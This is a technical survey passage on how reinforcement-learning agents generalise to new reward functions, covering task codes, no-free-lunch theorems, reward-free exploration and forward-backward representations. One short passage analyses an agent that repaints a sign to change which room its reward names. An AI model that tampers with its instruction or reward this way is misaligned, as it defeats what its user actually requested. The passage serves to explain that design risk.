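Schaul and colleagues tested their universal value function on goals that they had left out of training. In a small lava world, they trained it on a random half of the possible goals and found useful performance on the other half. In the grid of four connected rooms, they used goals in three rooms for training and goals in the fourth for testing. The agent scored 24 percent, plus or minus 8, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 100. Its training data included states in the fourth room, but never as goals. The gap makes sense because a random half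 of the goals leaves every test goal with close neighbours in the training set.

Both experiments used correct values calculated in advance. Veeriah and colleagues ran a harder one, in which the agent had to learn from its own experience of a grid world with two rooms, a door, two switches and a block it could push. Each goal was one of 5,728 possible images of the grid, and the agent received −0.1 for every step until its view matched the goal image exactly. It had no list of goals at the start, so it added each new image it saw to a collection and picked its next goal from there.

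When Veeriah and colleagues allowed every image as a goal, the agent mastered them all after about 3 million steps. In a second experiment, they barred the agent from pursuing some of the images as goals or learning about them as goals. It still learned to reach 60 percent of these held-out goals. Another agent had the same network and made the same number of updates, but learned only about the goal it was currently pursuing. It reached essentially none of the held-out goals and struggled even in the first experiment.

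The 60 percent figure is good evidence that a network can generalise across goals, but the held-out goals were new only in a narrow sense. Every held-out image was a new combination of familiar agent positions, block positions and door states. The agent was also free to pass through those situations during training. The failure of the comparison agent suggests that training on a variety of goals isn't enough unless the agent also learns about goals other than its current one from each piece of experience.

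Nasiriany and colleagues later tested richer tasks. They trained simulated robots to put blocks in a box and fit shelves to a pole, then gave them goal distributions not seen in training. Their method completed far more of the subtasks than hindsight experience replay did. However, it had 30 to 50 examples of each subtask being done, while hindsight experience replay had none and used the finished arrangement as its goal. The comparison is therefore better evidence for splitting up a long task than for goal distributions themselves.

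Di Ventura and colleagues separate an agent's regret on a new reward into three parts: error from failing to find the best policy the agent has learned, error from compressing the reward into a code, and error in the learned estimates. They compared several designs in a four-room grid with 104 states, which is small enough to calculate each part exactly. Some designs remove one source of error entirely, but the designs had similar total errors. This result may not hold in larger environments.

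### Agents that find out the task for themselves

All these agents learn their task from a code before they act. Ollivier notes that zero-shot learning assumes the reward is fully known by then, and thinks *meta-reinforcement learning* is probably a better approach when it isn't. A meta-learned agent also trains on many tasks, but it gets no code and instead observes and remembers rewards as it acts. Training favours whichever way of exploring and then settling on a behaviour earns the most reward across the prior.

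If the agent can walk back out of the rooms in the example with rewards 1 and 2, it can try A first. Under reward 1, it sees a reward of 1 and stays, for a return of 9. Under reward 2, it sees no reward, walks back to the hall and reaches B at step 3, for a return of 7.29. The average is about 8.1, which is less than the 9 it would get with a code but far more than the 5.4 it gets from committing to C.

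The averaging result doesn't apply to this agent, because its behaviour depends on which reward it is facing. This requires memory, because the hall looks the same at step 2 as at the start, and if the agent forgot what it found in A, it would have no reason to choose a different door. The agent also needs to be able to undo mistakes. In the original building it stays in the first room it enters, so learning that it chose badly doesn't help, and the best it can do is again 5.4.

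Eric Jang's essay *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021) describes a related approach, in which a network learns to turn an agent's current policy and its recorded experience into a better policy. Jang and his colleagues trained a network to predict improved behaviour from a video of a weaker attempt.

Whether to tell an agent its task or let it find out depends largely on what the user can provide. Telling it with a code requires someone to specify the reward in advance. Letting it find out by trial and error requires a reward signal while the agent is working, and a user who can tolerate some wrong guesses. A person who can recognise a good result but can't define one would have to use trial and error.

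### One reward in disguise

A serious objection to training on many reward functions is that any distribution of rewards can be rewritten as a single reward. The sign in the hall illustrates this, because it can count as part of the state or as a task code.

Let the new state be the pair (s, z), where z is drawn from the prior at the start of each attempt and stays fixed until the end. Define a single reward function R(s, z) = r_z(s), where r_z is the reward function that z stands for, or the average if several reward functions share that code. A policy that takes s and z as input is then an ordinary policy on the new state, and its expected return on R is exactly J, the average over the prior. So an agent that is optimal across the distribution of reward functions is also optimal for the single reward function R.

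Some researchers include the task in the state. In an essay, Jang puts the task objective into the initial state and then writes one reward function. Nasiriany and colleagues' program adds the task parameters to the state before every update.

The objection is mathematically correct, and it rules out any general theorem that many rewards are better than one. But calling them one reward doesn't make training easier. Jang points out that measuring a robot's success rate on a single task to within a couple of percent can take thousands of trials. A robot with a million possible instructions still has to do well on all of them, whether they count as tasks or as starting states. An instruction it never encountered in training is no easier to handle when it's called a new starting state.

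The two descriptions also give the learner different information. A learner that treats (s, z) as a single state cannot know that door A leads to the same room under every code, so it has to learn this separately for each one, whereas a learner that knows which part is the code can go through door A once and reuse that experience for every code. Veeriah and colleagues' comparison comes close to measuring this advantage. Both of their agents read the goal as an input, so both were in effect pursuing the same single reward, but only the agent that reused its experience across goals generalised to held-out goals.

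Under either description, a designer can also check whether a set of rewards is diverse in a way that matters by comparing the best expected return with and without the code. For rewards 1 and 2, the difference is 9 − 5.4 = 3.6. For a thousand reward functions that all give the highest reward in room A, the difference is zero.

The last difference is that an agent may be able to change an instruction that is physically part of the world, whereas a task code stays fixed during an attempt by definition. Suppose the sign in the hall names room A, and R gives a reward of 1 per step in whichever room the sign names. Door A is locked, and the key is in B. Fetching the key earns 7.29, as before. If the agent can instead spend one step repainting the sign to say "B", it reaches B at step 2 and earns 8.1, so repainting is the better policy for an agent that maximises R. If the request for A had set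 the reward function at the start, repainting the sign would not earn the agent any reward.

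## Why nothing carries over without assumptions about the tasks

The new tasks in these tests were made of familiar parts, which greatly helped the agents that coped with new rewards. If a designer who knows nothing about future tasks trains an agent on rewards drawn from all possible reward functions, favouring none, the agent can't learn anything about unseen rewards from the ones it sees. The *no-free-lunch theorems* make this precise.

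### What the theorems assume

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the best-known version, which is about search. A search algorithm faces an unknown function that assigns a value to each point in some set. It picks points one at a time, using everything it has seen so far to choose the next. Averaged over all possible functions, the probability of seeing any given sequence of values is the same for every algorithm. So an algorithm that climbs towards higher values is no better on average at finding a maximum than one that heads for lower values or picks points at random.

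The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The points and the possible values are finite in number.
- The algorithm never tries a point twice, or its repeats don't count.
- Performance depends only on the values found, so computing time is free.
- Every function has the same weight in the average.

The result depends mostly on the last assumption, that all functions get equal weight. This amounts to drawing the value at each point at random, independently of every other point. Each new point then has the same distribution of values whatever the algorithm has seen, so no choice of the next point is better than another. Wolpert and Macready note that the values needn't be equally likely. The result still holds if the value 1 is rare, as long as the values are drawn independently from the same distribution at every point.

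This applies to rewards if the points are states and the values are rewards. Another version covers learners that get a fixed sample and have to predict the rest. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that all such learners have the same expected error outside the sample when every function has equal weight, provided the error measure meets some common conditions.

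That version applies to an agent that learns its task from examples. Frans, Park and colleagues built such an agent in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024). It receives 32 states with the reward in each, and a network turns these into a task code. If rewards at different states are independent, the 32 examples give no information about the reward in any other state. Frans and colleagues add that completely random reward functions can't be compressed, which is a problem for any method that relies on a short code.

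The theorems don't limit an agent that receives the whole reward function and has time to plan for it from scratch, because it has nothing to guess.

### Two rooms shown and two hidden

Suppose each of the four rooms gives a reward of either +1 or −1 per step, and all 16 combinations are equally likely. The agent sees the rewards in A and B, then chooses a door. Three times in four, at least one of those rooms gives +1, and the agent should choose a room that does. If both give −1, it does better to try C or D, where the average reward is 0. Its expected reward once it is in a room is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75 per step, and no rule can do better.

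Now suppose the reward in C is always the opposite of the reward in A, and likewise for D and B. An agent that knows this gets 1 every time, because when both rooms on show are bad, both rooms behind the other doors are good. If instead C always equals A and D always equals B, the same behaviour averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. The mean of the two results is 0.75.

In that second case the agent hasn't made a mistake, since all four rooms are bad whenever A and B are. A wrong assumption lowers the agent's reward when one hidden room is good and the agent picks the other. The table covers all 16 reward functions, with four in each of the four middle columns. The rows differ only in what the agent does when A and B both give a reward of −1.

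| If A and B are both bad | C opposite to A, D opposite to B | C same as A, D same as B | C opposite to A, D same as B | C same as A, D opposite to B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Go to D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Toss a coin between C and D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Go to A anyway | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every way of choosing between the hidden rooms averages 0.75. Going to A anyway does worse, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the agent has already seen A. An agent that ignored the examples would average 0, so the examples add 0.75, all of it from knowing what is in A and B and when to avoid them.

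To choose between the first two rows, we have to assume how likely each column is. If the third column is more likely than the fourth, the agent should go to C. Wolpert and Macready describe this as alignment between an algorithm and the problems it will face. The algorithm's expected performance is the inner product of two lists, one containing its score on each problem and the other containing each problem's probability.

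### The objection that the world isn't random

Real tasks have structure, unlike coin tosses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the idea that a general learner has no structure to exploit "misguided" and says it "seems absurd" for any real situation. People constantly make general assumptions about the world, and these usually work well.

The theorem's exact condition is demanding. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, prove that all non-repeating algorithms perform equally well on average exactly when shuffling a function's values among the points never changes the function's probability. With four rooms and two possible rewards, a designer could choose any of 65,535 non-empty sets of reward functions and treat the functions in it as equally likely, but only 31 of those sets meet the condition. That share shrinks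 extremely fast as the number of states grows.

But one of those 31 is the set of four goal-reaching rewards, a natural choice for training. If the reward is equally likely to be in any room, an agent that remembers where it has looked needs 2.5 tries on average, whatever order it tries the doors in. In this case the agent does learn about the other rooms from an empty one, because finding nothing in A raises the chance for each remaining room from 1/4 to 1/3. But the chances rise equally, so the agent still has no reason to prefer one door.

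The theorem is weaker still for continuous quantities, such as a robot's joint angles. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that it holds for them only in a few extreme cases. In other cases, some algorithms can outperform others by making better use of the probability model for the functions, so they still need such a model.

Wolpert agrees that real problems aren't uniformly distributed and says the theorem doesn't imply that they are. He regards the uniform average as a tool for comparing algorithms. He also argues that knowing the distribution is uneven isn't enough to choose an algorithm. If one averages over all possible distributions of problems, rather than over all problems, all algorithms again perform equally well. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) describes a version without averaging, in which every learning algorithm has some situation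 where its expected error is above 1/4 while another algorithm makes no errors.

This is a problem for tests on held-out goals. Researchers usually keep whichever method does best on data it didn't train on. Wolpert shows that choosing the method that does *worst* on such data works equally well on average over all problems, though he concedes that it is hard to construct cases where this choice does better. Preferring the usual practice means assuming that future problems resemble the held-out ones in some way, and he says nobody has stated that assumption formally.

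So the objection is right that the world has structure, but the designer still has to specify it. Igel and Toussaint give a mild example, a limit on how much the value can change between neighbouring points. Suppose the four rooms stand in a row, rewards can be −1, 0 or 1, and rewards in neighbouring rooms never differ by more than 1. An agent that sees a reward of 1 in B then knows that the reward in C is at least 0. This limit is enough to make some choices better than others, but it is an assumption about the tasks and could be false.

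### Whether fixed dynamics are assumption enough

In *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) seek an agent that can learn new tasks quickly without anyone designing the training tasks. They acknowledge that the no-free-lunch theorem might suggest this would fail, but reply that their tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in the reward. They call this "an inductive bias with which we pay for our lunch".

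Their analysis starts with goal-reaching tasks. The dynamics are deterministic, and the agent earns a reward only if it is in an unknown goal state at the end of an episode. It explores until that happens and then returns to the same state in every later episode. Let p(s) be the probability that s is the goal, and q(s) the probability that an exploring agent ends an episode in s. Gupta and colleagues consider only agents that don't remember failed attempts, so each episode succeeds with the same probability q(s), and the average number of episodes needed to find goal s is 1/q(s). Averaging over the possible goals gives

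expected search time = Σₛ p(s)/q(s)

The designer wants the q that minimizes the expected search time. Moving a small probability ε from state a to state b makes a slower to find and b faster to find. To first order, this adds ε p(a)/q(a)² to the expected search time and subtracts ε p(b)/q(b)². At the best q no such move can help, so p(s)/q(s)² must be the same for every state. Therefore q(s) is proportional to √p(s), and the minimum expected search time is (Σₛ √p(s))².

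Suppose the goal is in A with probability 0.64, in B or C with probability 0.16 each, and in D with probability 0.04. The square roots are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 1.8.

| Goal | Probability p | Best search probability q | Episodes with the best q | Episodes with uniform q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.444 | 2.25 | 4 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.222 | 4.5 | 4 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.222 | 4.5 | 4 |
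| D | 0.04 | 0.111 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | | | 3.24 | 4 |

The square-root rule cuts the average search time by about a fifth, but the agent needs 9 episodes if the goal is in D. Searching each room in proportion to its probability saves no time on average, because every term p/q is then 1 and the average is again 4. Finding a goal in D then takes 25 episodes.

Gupta and colleagues propose that a designer who doesn't know p should minimise the search time for the worst possible p. The worst p puts the goal in whichever state the agent visits least often. With four states, at least one has a q of 1/4 or less, so the worst case is never better than 4 episodes. Uniform search takes 4 episodes wherever the goal is, and it is the only q that does.

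Memory matters more than any of these choices. An agent that remembers failures and tries the rooms in the order A, B, C, D needs 1.6 episodes on average under the same p, and at most 4. If it tries the rooms in random order, it needs 2.5 on average wherever the goal is. Gupta and colleagues say that their results give only a lower bound on what unrestricted learners can do, and in this example the bound is loose.

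### The worst case is also a choice about goals

If a designer thinks all goals are equally likely, the square-root rule leads to uniform search. Planning for the worst case also leads to uniform search, so it produces the same agent. This may be sensible, but the agent spends as much time on a goal that nobody will ever request as on one that people request daily.

It also depends on what counts as a separate goal. Suppose the state records which half of room D the agent is standing in. There are now five states besides the hall, so uniform search ends 40 percent of episodes in D and 20 percent in each other room. This more detailed description raises the search time for a goal in A from 4 episodes to 5, although the building and the requests are the same.

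The designer must also choose which kinds of task the worst case includes. To cover reward functions in general, Gupta and colleagues consider tasks that give a reward only if the agent's whole course of action exactly matches a hidden target. The best worst-case strategy is to try all courses of action equally often. With four distinct actions available at each of ten steps, that takes 4¹⁰ episodes on average, a little over a million. Gupta and colleagues point out that this guarantee is generally loose for ordinary rewards, which can give hints along the way. The example still shows that worst-case guarantees can weaken as the set of tasks grows.

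The guarantee is weaker still if the agent never finds out which reward applies. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that when the set of possible reward functions is rich enough, every policy loses at least half the attainable value on one of them or comes arbitrarily close to doing so. For example, returns on task 2 range from −9 to 9, and a policy that earns x on it earns −x on its exact opposite. The policy therefore falls short of the best return by 9 − x on one task and 9 + x on the other. These shortfalls add up to 18, so at least one of them is 9 or more, which is half of the full range.

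*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a similar bound for an agent that does observe rewards but can't rule out any way they might be wrong. The agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. Even the rewards shown in A and B are useful only if the agent can assume they are related to the true ones.

The choice between averages and worst cases matters even where the no-free-lunch theorem applies. If the goal is equally likely to be behind any of four doors and the agent remembers which doors it has tried, a fixed order and a random order both take 2.5 tries on average. But the fixed order always takes 4 tries when the goal is behind its last door, while the random order averages 2.5 wherever the goal is. Wolpert and Macready say that their theorems don't directly address such differences.

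A designer with a rough idea of p doesn't have to plan for the worst case. Suppose she is 80 percent sure of the probabilities in the table and thinks that, if they are wrong, A and D have swapped places. Blending the two possibilities gives 0.52 for A and 0.16 for each other room. Applying the square-root rule to the blend gives an average of 3.69 episodes, fewer than uniform search takes. Worst-case planning makes more sense if she can't put rough numbers on her uncertainty, or if failing at a rare task would be especially bad.

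### What Gupta and colleagues found in practice

The practical method has two stages. First, DIAYN, an existing skill-learning algorithm, explores without a task reward and learns varied behaviours, each with its own reward function. Those reward functions then serve as training tasks for MAML, a meta-learning algorithm that looks for initial weights from which a network can learn a new task with little further training.

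Gupta and colleagues tested it in three simulated environments: a point moving on a plane, a running cheetah and a walking ant. They generated 50 training tasks for the point and 20 each for the other two. In the test tasks, the point and the ant had to reach given positions, and the cheetah had to reach given speeds. They reported learning curves averaged over 20 test tasks and three random seeds.

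In all three environments, the agents learned new tasks faster than agents that started from scratch. They also beat agents pretrained to seek novelty and agents that fine-tuned the best DIAYN behaviour. Training on hand-designed tasks gave a faster start for the point and the cheetah, but the unsupervised method caught up, after about 100 steps for the point. For the ant, training on hand-designed tasks remained better. When the hand-designed tasks were a poor match for the test, training on them often worked less well than the unsupervised method.

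Gupta and colleagues also replaced DIAYN's learned reward functions with ones from a network with random weights. Even training on these improved on learning from scratch for the point and the ant. They conclude that part of the benefit comes from interacting with the environment, whatever the exact tasks. The generated tasks also differed from the test tasks, and many involved irrelevant behaviour such as jumping and falling.

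These results are good evidence that a designer can get useful pretraining without listing the tasks, but weaker evidence that the method assumed nothing beyond the dynamics. Rewards from a random network usually vary fairly smoothly with the state, as do rewards for position and speed. Rewards drawn independently for every state would have been a much harder test. Results from three environments with similar kinds of goals also can't show how well the method would work on very different tasks.

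### How much shared dynamics buy

Suppose the hall has a keypad, and four of its 1,000 three-digit codes each open a different door. An agent that doesn't know the codes and doesn't remember its failures needs 1,000 attempts on average to get into the room with the reward. After pretraining in the building, it knows all four codes and needs four attempts on average. If somebody tells it which room has the reward, it needs one.

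Pretraining has made the search 250 times shorter here with no information about tasks, so it can help a great deal when the dynamics are fixed. The same is probably true of the ant, which has to control its legs before it can reach any goal. But no amount of practice with the keypad will reduce the 4 attempts to one. That requires information about the reward, either from a user or from a prior that favours some rooms.

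Dynamics also determine which differences between reward functions an agent can ignore. Ollivier notes that learning useful representations doesn't require an informative prior, because the dynamics supply structure even if each state's reward is independent of the others. For example, a code for the four rooms can leave out the hall's reward. This helps an agent compress a reward function it receives in full, but it doesn't help an agent that has seen only A and B guess what is in C.

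Knowing which states are a step apart can make such guesses possible, but only when combined with an assumption about rewards, such as the limit on how much they differ between neighbouring rooms. The layout of doors and corridors doesn't determine whether neighbouring rooms have similar rewards. Frans and colleagues' agent has to make this kind of guess from its 32 examples. They chose their reward prior by hand and call the choice "somewhat ad hoc".

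## Learning a model that can serve any reward function

The no-free-lunch theorems don't rule out every way to avoid choosing a reward prior. Since the dynamics don't depend on the reward, the agent can learn them during pretraining and plan only when it receives the whole reward function.

Suppose it learns P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. When a reward function r arrives, the agent gives every state a value of 0 and repeats this update until the values settle:

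V(s) ← r(s) + γ max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

This procedure is *value iteration*, and the final values identify the best action in every state. Once the agent has tried each of the four doors, it knows everything about the building. If somebody then sets task 2 and locks door A, the agent goes to B, the best room left, while the specialist from task 1 could only pick at random.

### Exploring for every reward at once

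In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much exploration an agent needs before it can plan for any reward function. Their agent first explores an environment with S states and A actions for a number of episodes, each H steps long, without seeing rewards. It then receives a reward function, possibly the hardest one, with rewards between 0 and 1, and must compute a good policy using only the data it recorded.

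Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For every state and every step of the episode, invent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and use an existing learning algorithm to find policies that collect it. On arrival, act at random, so that every action gets a try.
2. Run these policies in random order and record what happens.
3. Estimate P by counting how often each action led to each next state.
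4. When a real reward function arrives, plan with the estimated P.

The invented rewards in the first step are goal-reaching rewards, used only to get the agent everywhere. With high probability, the agent's policies then fall short of the best return by at most ε on every reward function at once. For small ε, the number of episodes grows in proportion to H⁵S²A/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes to give this guarantee.

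One set of records is enough because the estimated model gives every policy's value to within a small error, whatever the reward. Its estimate can therefore be only slightly too low for the best policy and only slightly too high for the policy the planner picks, so the planner's policy is nearly as good as the best one.

An agent that knows its reward in advance needs only about H²SA/ε² episodes, so being ready for every reward takes S times as many. Suppose each button in a lift takes the agent to one of 100 floors, all almost equally likely. With one known reward, the agent only has to estimate the average reward from each button, and the number of presses this takes doesn't depend on the number of floors. To be ready for every reward, it has to estimate each button's probability of reaching each floor, because somebody might later reward exactly those floors that one button reaches slightly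 more often. This takes more presses when there are more floors.

Ignoring constants and powers of H, exploring for every reward takes about as much data as exploring afresh for S separate rewards, where S is the number of states. In a world of 100 states, that saves data for a designer who expects to revise the reward hundreds of times. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) motivates the approach by noting that designers often craft rewards by hand and may have to try several. But S can grow very fast. If the state also records whether each of 20 lamps is on, every position in the building becomes 2²⁰ states, about a million, and S² grows by a factor of about a trillion.

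The limit on the size of rewards is also an assumption about tasks. It lets the algorithm neglect states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they contribute almost nothing to any return. Suppose the best policy for reaching some state gets there once in a million attempts. With rewards of at most 1, neglecting that state hardly matters. But if somebody later values it a million times more than anything else, the same guarantee requires an ε a million times smaller, and therefore a trillion times as many episodes.

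Assuming that the environment has a simpler structure can also reduce the amount of data needed. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) applies the two-phase method to *linear* environments, where a list of d features determines the dynamics. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) finds that learning without the reward is no harder in such environments than learning with it. However, the usual definition of a linear environment also requires the reward to be a weighted sum of the same features, so somebody has to supply features that suit both the dynamics and the tasks.

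### Successor features

Even with a perfect model, an agent must plan from scratch for every reward function. *Successor features*, a technique from 2017, let it do most of that planning in advance for rewards of a particular form.

A designer first chooses k features, which are functions φ₁, …, φₖ of the state, and assumes that every reward will be a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

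The successor features ψ of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect to collect:

ψᵢ = expected value of φᵢ(s₀) + γ φᵢ(s₁) + γ² φᵢ(s₂) + …

The weights don't change over time, so they can be taken outside the sum. The expected return is therefore w₁ψ₁ + … + wₖψₖ, the dot product of the weights and the successor features. Once the agent has ψ for a policy, it can score that policy on any reward of this form with k multiplications.

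The light and warmth scores from Vamplew and colleagues' argument, where room B has 0.6 of each, can serve as features. The successor features of each of the four doors are then its discounted totals of light and warmth.

| Door | Light total | Warmth total | Return with weights (1, 1) | Return with weights (1, −1) | Return with weights (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | −9 |
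| B | 5.4 | 5.4 | 10.8 | 0 | −10.8 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 9 | −9 | −9 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent goes to B if its user wants both light and warmth, to A if the user wants light but dislikes warmth, and to D if the user dislikes both.

Now suppose that A and C each give a reward of 1, and B and D give nothing. To match the rewards in A and C, the weights on light and warmth must both be 1. But those weights give B a reward of 1.2 instead of 0, so no pair of weights can express this reward function. If the agent fits the weights by least squares, counting the rooms equally, it sets both to about 0.58. The fitted reward is then 0.58 in A and C and 0.70 in B, so the agent goes to B, earns nothing, and has a regret of 9.

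The agent has learned a policy that reaches A, and it would follow that policy if given the weights (1, 0). It fails because the weights that best fit the reward select the wrong policy.

In larger environments there are too many policies to list. In *The Laplacian Keyboard*, Chandrasekar and Machado (2026) train one network to estimate ψ for a family of policies, using the weights w as the task code, as Borsa and colleagues did. The program draws w at random and picks a recorded move from one state to the next. It adjusts its estimate of ψ towards the features of the new state plus γ times its estimate of ψ from that state onward. The policy for w learns to favour actions with a high value of w · ψ. When given a task, the agent fits w to a sample of states with known rewards and runs the matching policy.

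Every w defines a reward function, so the distribution of w is a prior over rewards, even though this looks like learning without rewards. Chandrasekar and Machado choose a broad prior. The designer also limits the possible rewards by choosing the features, and Ollivier showed that the features carry their own implicit prior.

### Forward-backward representations

In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) wanted to remove the hand-chosen features. Their method predicts visits to every state instead of totals of a few features, and it represents these predictions in a form that a network can store.

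Let M_z(s, a, s′) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for code z. This is the occupancy measure without the factor 1 − γ, for a given starting point. Touati and Ollivier write it as a product:

M_z(s, a, s′) = F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

F and B are lists of d numbers, the dot multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, and ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that comes from s′. The forward list F summarises where the agent will go from here, and the backward list B summarises how it can get to s′. Researchers call the pair a *forward-backward representation*, or FB. The method works as follows:

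1. In every state, the policy for code z takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z.
2. Without any task reward, the program trains F and B on recorded moves so that their product matches the visits this policy would make. It draws the codes at random.
3. When a reward function arrives, the agent computes its task code z as the average of r(s′)B(s′) over states from the training distribution.
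4. The agent runs the policy for that code.

If the product is exact, that policy is optimal, and the proof is short. The value of taking action a in state s, and then following the policy for z, is the sum of all future visits multiplied by their rewards:

Σ M_z(s, a, s′) r(s′) = F(s, a, z) · Σ ρ(s′) r(s′) B(s′) = F(s, a, z) · z

The last step holds because the sum in the middle is the definition of z. So F · z is the true value of each action under this policy, and the policy already takes the action with the largest F · z. The policy is therefore optimal, because changing its action in any state can't improve it.

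In the building, a code of four numbers is enough. We can leave out the hall, because every policy collects the same reward there, and suppose that the training data contain the four rooms equally often. Let B give each room its own position in the code, so B(A) = (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on. Going through door A leads to 9 discounted visits to room A, and ρ is 1/4, so F for door A must be (36, 0, 0, 0). On task 2, the code is z = (0.25, 0.2, −0.25, 0), and multiplying by 36 gives the correct returns for the four doors, which are 9, 7.2, −9 and 0.

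The same construction works in any finite environment. Touati and Ollivier let rewards depend on the action as well as the state, and prove that an exact representation exists if the code has at least as many numbers as there are state-action pairs. The code can then hold the entire reward function, so the agent loses no information about it when computing z.

The agent can also estimate z from a sample of rewards, but the sample should come from the same distribution as the training data. If the sample includes only rewards from rooms A and B, the average contains nothing from C and D, so their entries in z are 0. The agent then acts as if C and D had a reward of 0, which is an assumption about the task.

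Small errors in F and B do limited harm. If, for every starting point, the error in the predicted visits relative to ρ averages at most ε over the training data, the agent's regret is at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With an error of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the regret is at most 0.3.

Touati and Ollivier tested the method on two mazes, a simulated robot arm and a version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man. With the best code lengths, FB agents reached single targets as well as agents trained specifically for goal-reaching rewards. The FB agents could also go to the nearer of two targets, or avoid forbidden places that weren't specified in training, which an already trained goal-conditioned agent can't do. For these last two tasks, Touati and Ollivier show only example routes, without success rates.

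In Ms. Pac-Man, the backward list depended only on the player's position on the screen. This made training easier, and the agent could serve any reward based on that position, but not one based on where the monsters were. Touati and Ollivier recommend such restrictions when designers know what rewards will depend on, because planning for all rewards "may be too generic".

### What a shorter code leaves out

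An environment with a million states and four actions would need a code of four million numbers. Practical codes have perhaps 50 or 100. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that codes this short lose some information about the reward, and that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as if it were 0.

One of their examples shows how much an assumption about goals can reduce the numbers a code needs. An agent in a circular corridor with 12 positions can step forwards, step back or stay put. A code that is exact for every reward needs 12 × 3 = 36 numbers, but two are enough if people will only ever ask the agent to go to a single position.

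Let B be the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a position on the clock face, and let F be the coordinates of the position that an action leads to. The dot product of F with the goal's code is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest for the action that brings the agent closest to the goal. For an agent at 3 with a goal at 5, stepping forwards scores 0.87, staying put scores 0.5 and stepping back scores 0. These scores rank the actions correctly, although they aren't the correct values. Two coordinates would also be enough for a corridor with a thousand positions.

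The short code works only if the assumption about goals is true. Suppose the agent is rewarded equally at 12 and at 6, so that it should go to the nearer one. The two positions have opposite coordinates, which cancel when the agent adds them up. The task code is then (0, 0) and every action scores 0, so the agent has no basis for choosing one.

Even if the designer assumes nothing about the goals, the training method determines what the model keeps. FB training keeps whatever most reduces its error in predicting visits. Touati and Ollivier expect this to favour rewards that vary smoothly over long distances and to blur local detail. In their grid maze, an agent with a code of 25 numbers often stopped right next to its goal. They consider smoothness "a reasonable prior" when nothing else is known. This prior suits a robot that delivers to a general area of a building better than a robot that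 has to press a specific button.

A model for planning has the same problem. Zhu observes that a model only has to reproduce the properties that matter for its purpose, as a weather model does for forecasting. But the designer doesn't know the purpose before anyone has set a task. If a network learns to predict camera images and gets the same penalty for an error in any pixel, it will use more of its capacity on a large patterned wall than on a small warning light. This works well for some reward functions but very badly for others.

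### A proof that short codes fail on some rewards

Touati and Ollivier showed that a code with a number for every state and action is long enough. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* proves that nothing shorter can represent the visits exactly. If M is the table of discounted visits from every state-action pair to every other, it satisfies

M = I + γPM, and therefore (I − γP)M = I

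where P now holds the probabilities of moving between pairs under the policy, and I counts the visit at time 0. So M has an inverse, and no row of M can be a weighted sum of the others. A product of lists of d numbers has at most d rows that are independent in this way. The code must therefore be at least as long as the number of pairs. In environments with continuous states, such as most robots, no finite code is exact.

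With a shorter code, the agent's estimate of the best possible value is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards. This is less serious than it sounds, because multiplying a reward by a thousand also multiplies its values by a thousand. If the agent can't detect a reward at all, scaling up that reward can make the error as large as we like. Wrong values also don't always lead to wrong actions, as the clock face shows. But some rewards, like the one at 12 and 6, do cause real losses.

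The 2026 paper also questions whether FB training converges to the right answer. F predicts the visits of a policy that is itself defined by F, so the target changes as the agent learns, and the standard proof of convergence doesn't apply. In the paper's test, which used an environment with only three states and three actions, FB's predicted visit ratios were still off by about 0.04 after 100,000 training steps, and its policies still differed from the best ones.

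The proposed alternative, *one-step FB*, avoids the loop by predicting the visits of one fixed policy, the one that collected the data. The agent then picks the action that would be best if it followed that policy afterwards. In the three-state test, the errors fell below one in ten million within 40,000 steps. The comparison favours the new method, because predicting one fixed policy is much easier than finding the best policy for every reward. On tasks where the old policy has to change in several places before anything improves, one-step FB may miss the best behaviour.

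The paper then compared both methods in ten simulated domains. The table gives average scores in the eight domains where the agent receives the state directly instead of images. HILP and ICVF are rival methods that explicitly learn how far away goals are.

| Domain | FB | One-step FB | HILP | ICVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 393 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 116 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 352 | 546 |
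| Jaco | 10 | 22 | 20 | 23 |
| Ant in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 | 23 |
| Ant in a maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 19 | 29 |
| Moving a single cube | 2 | 3 | 30 | 13 |
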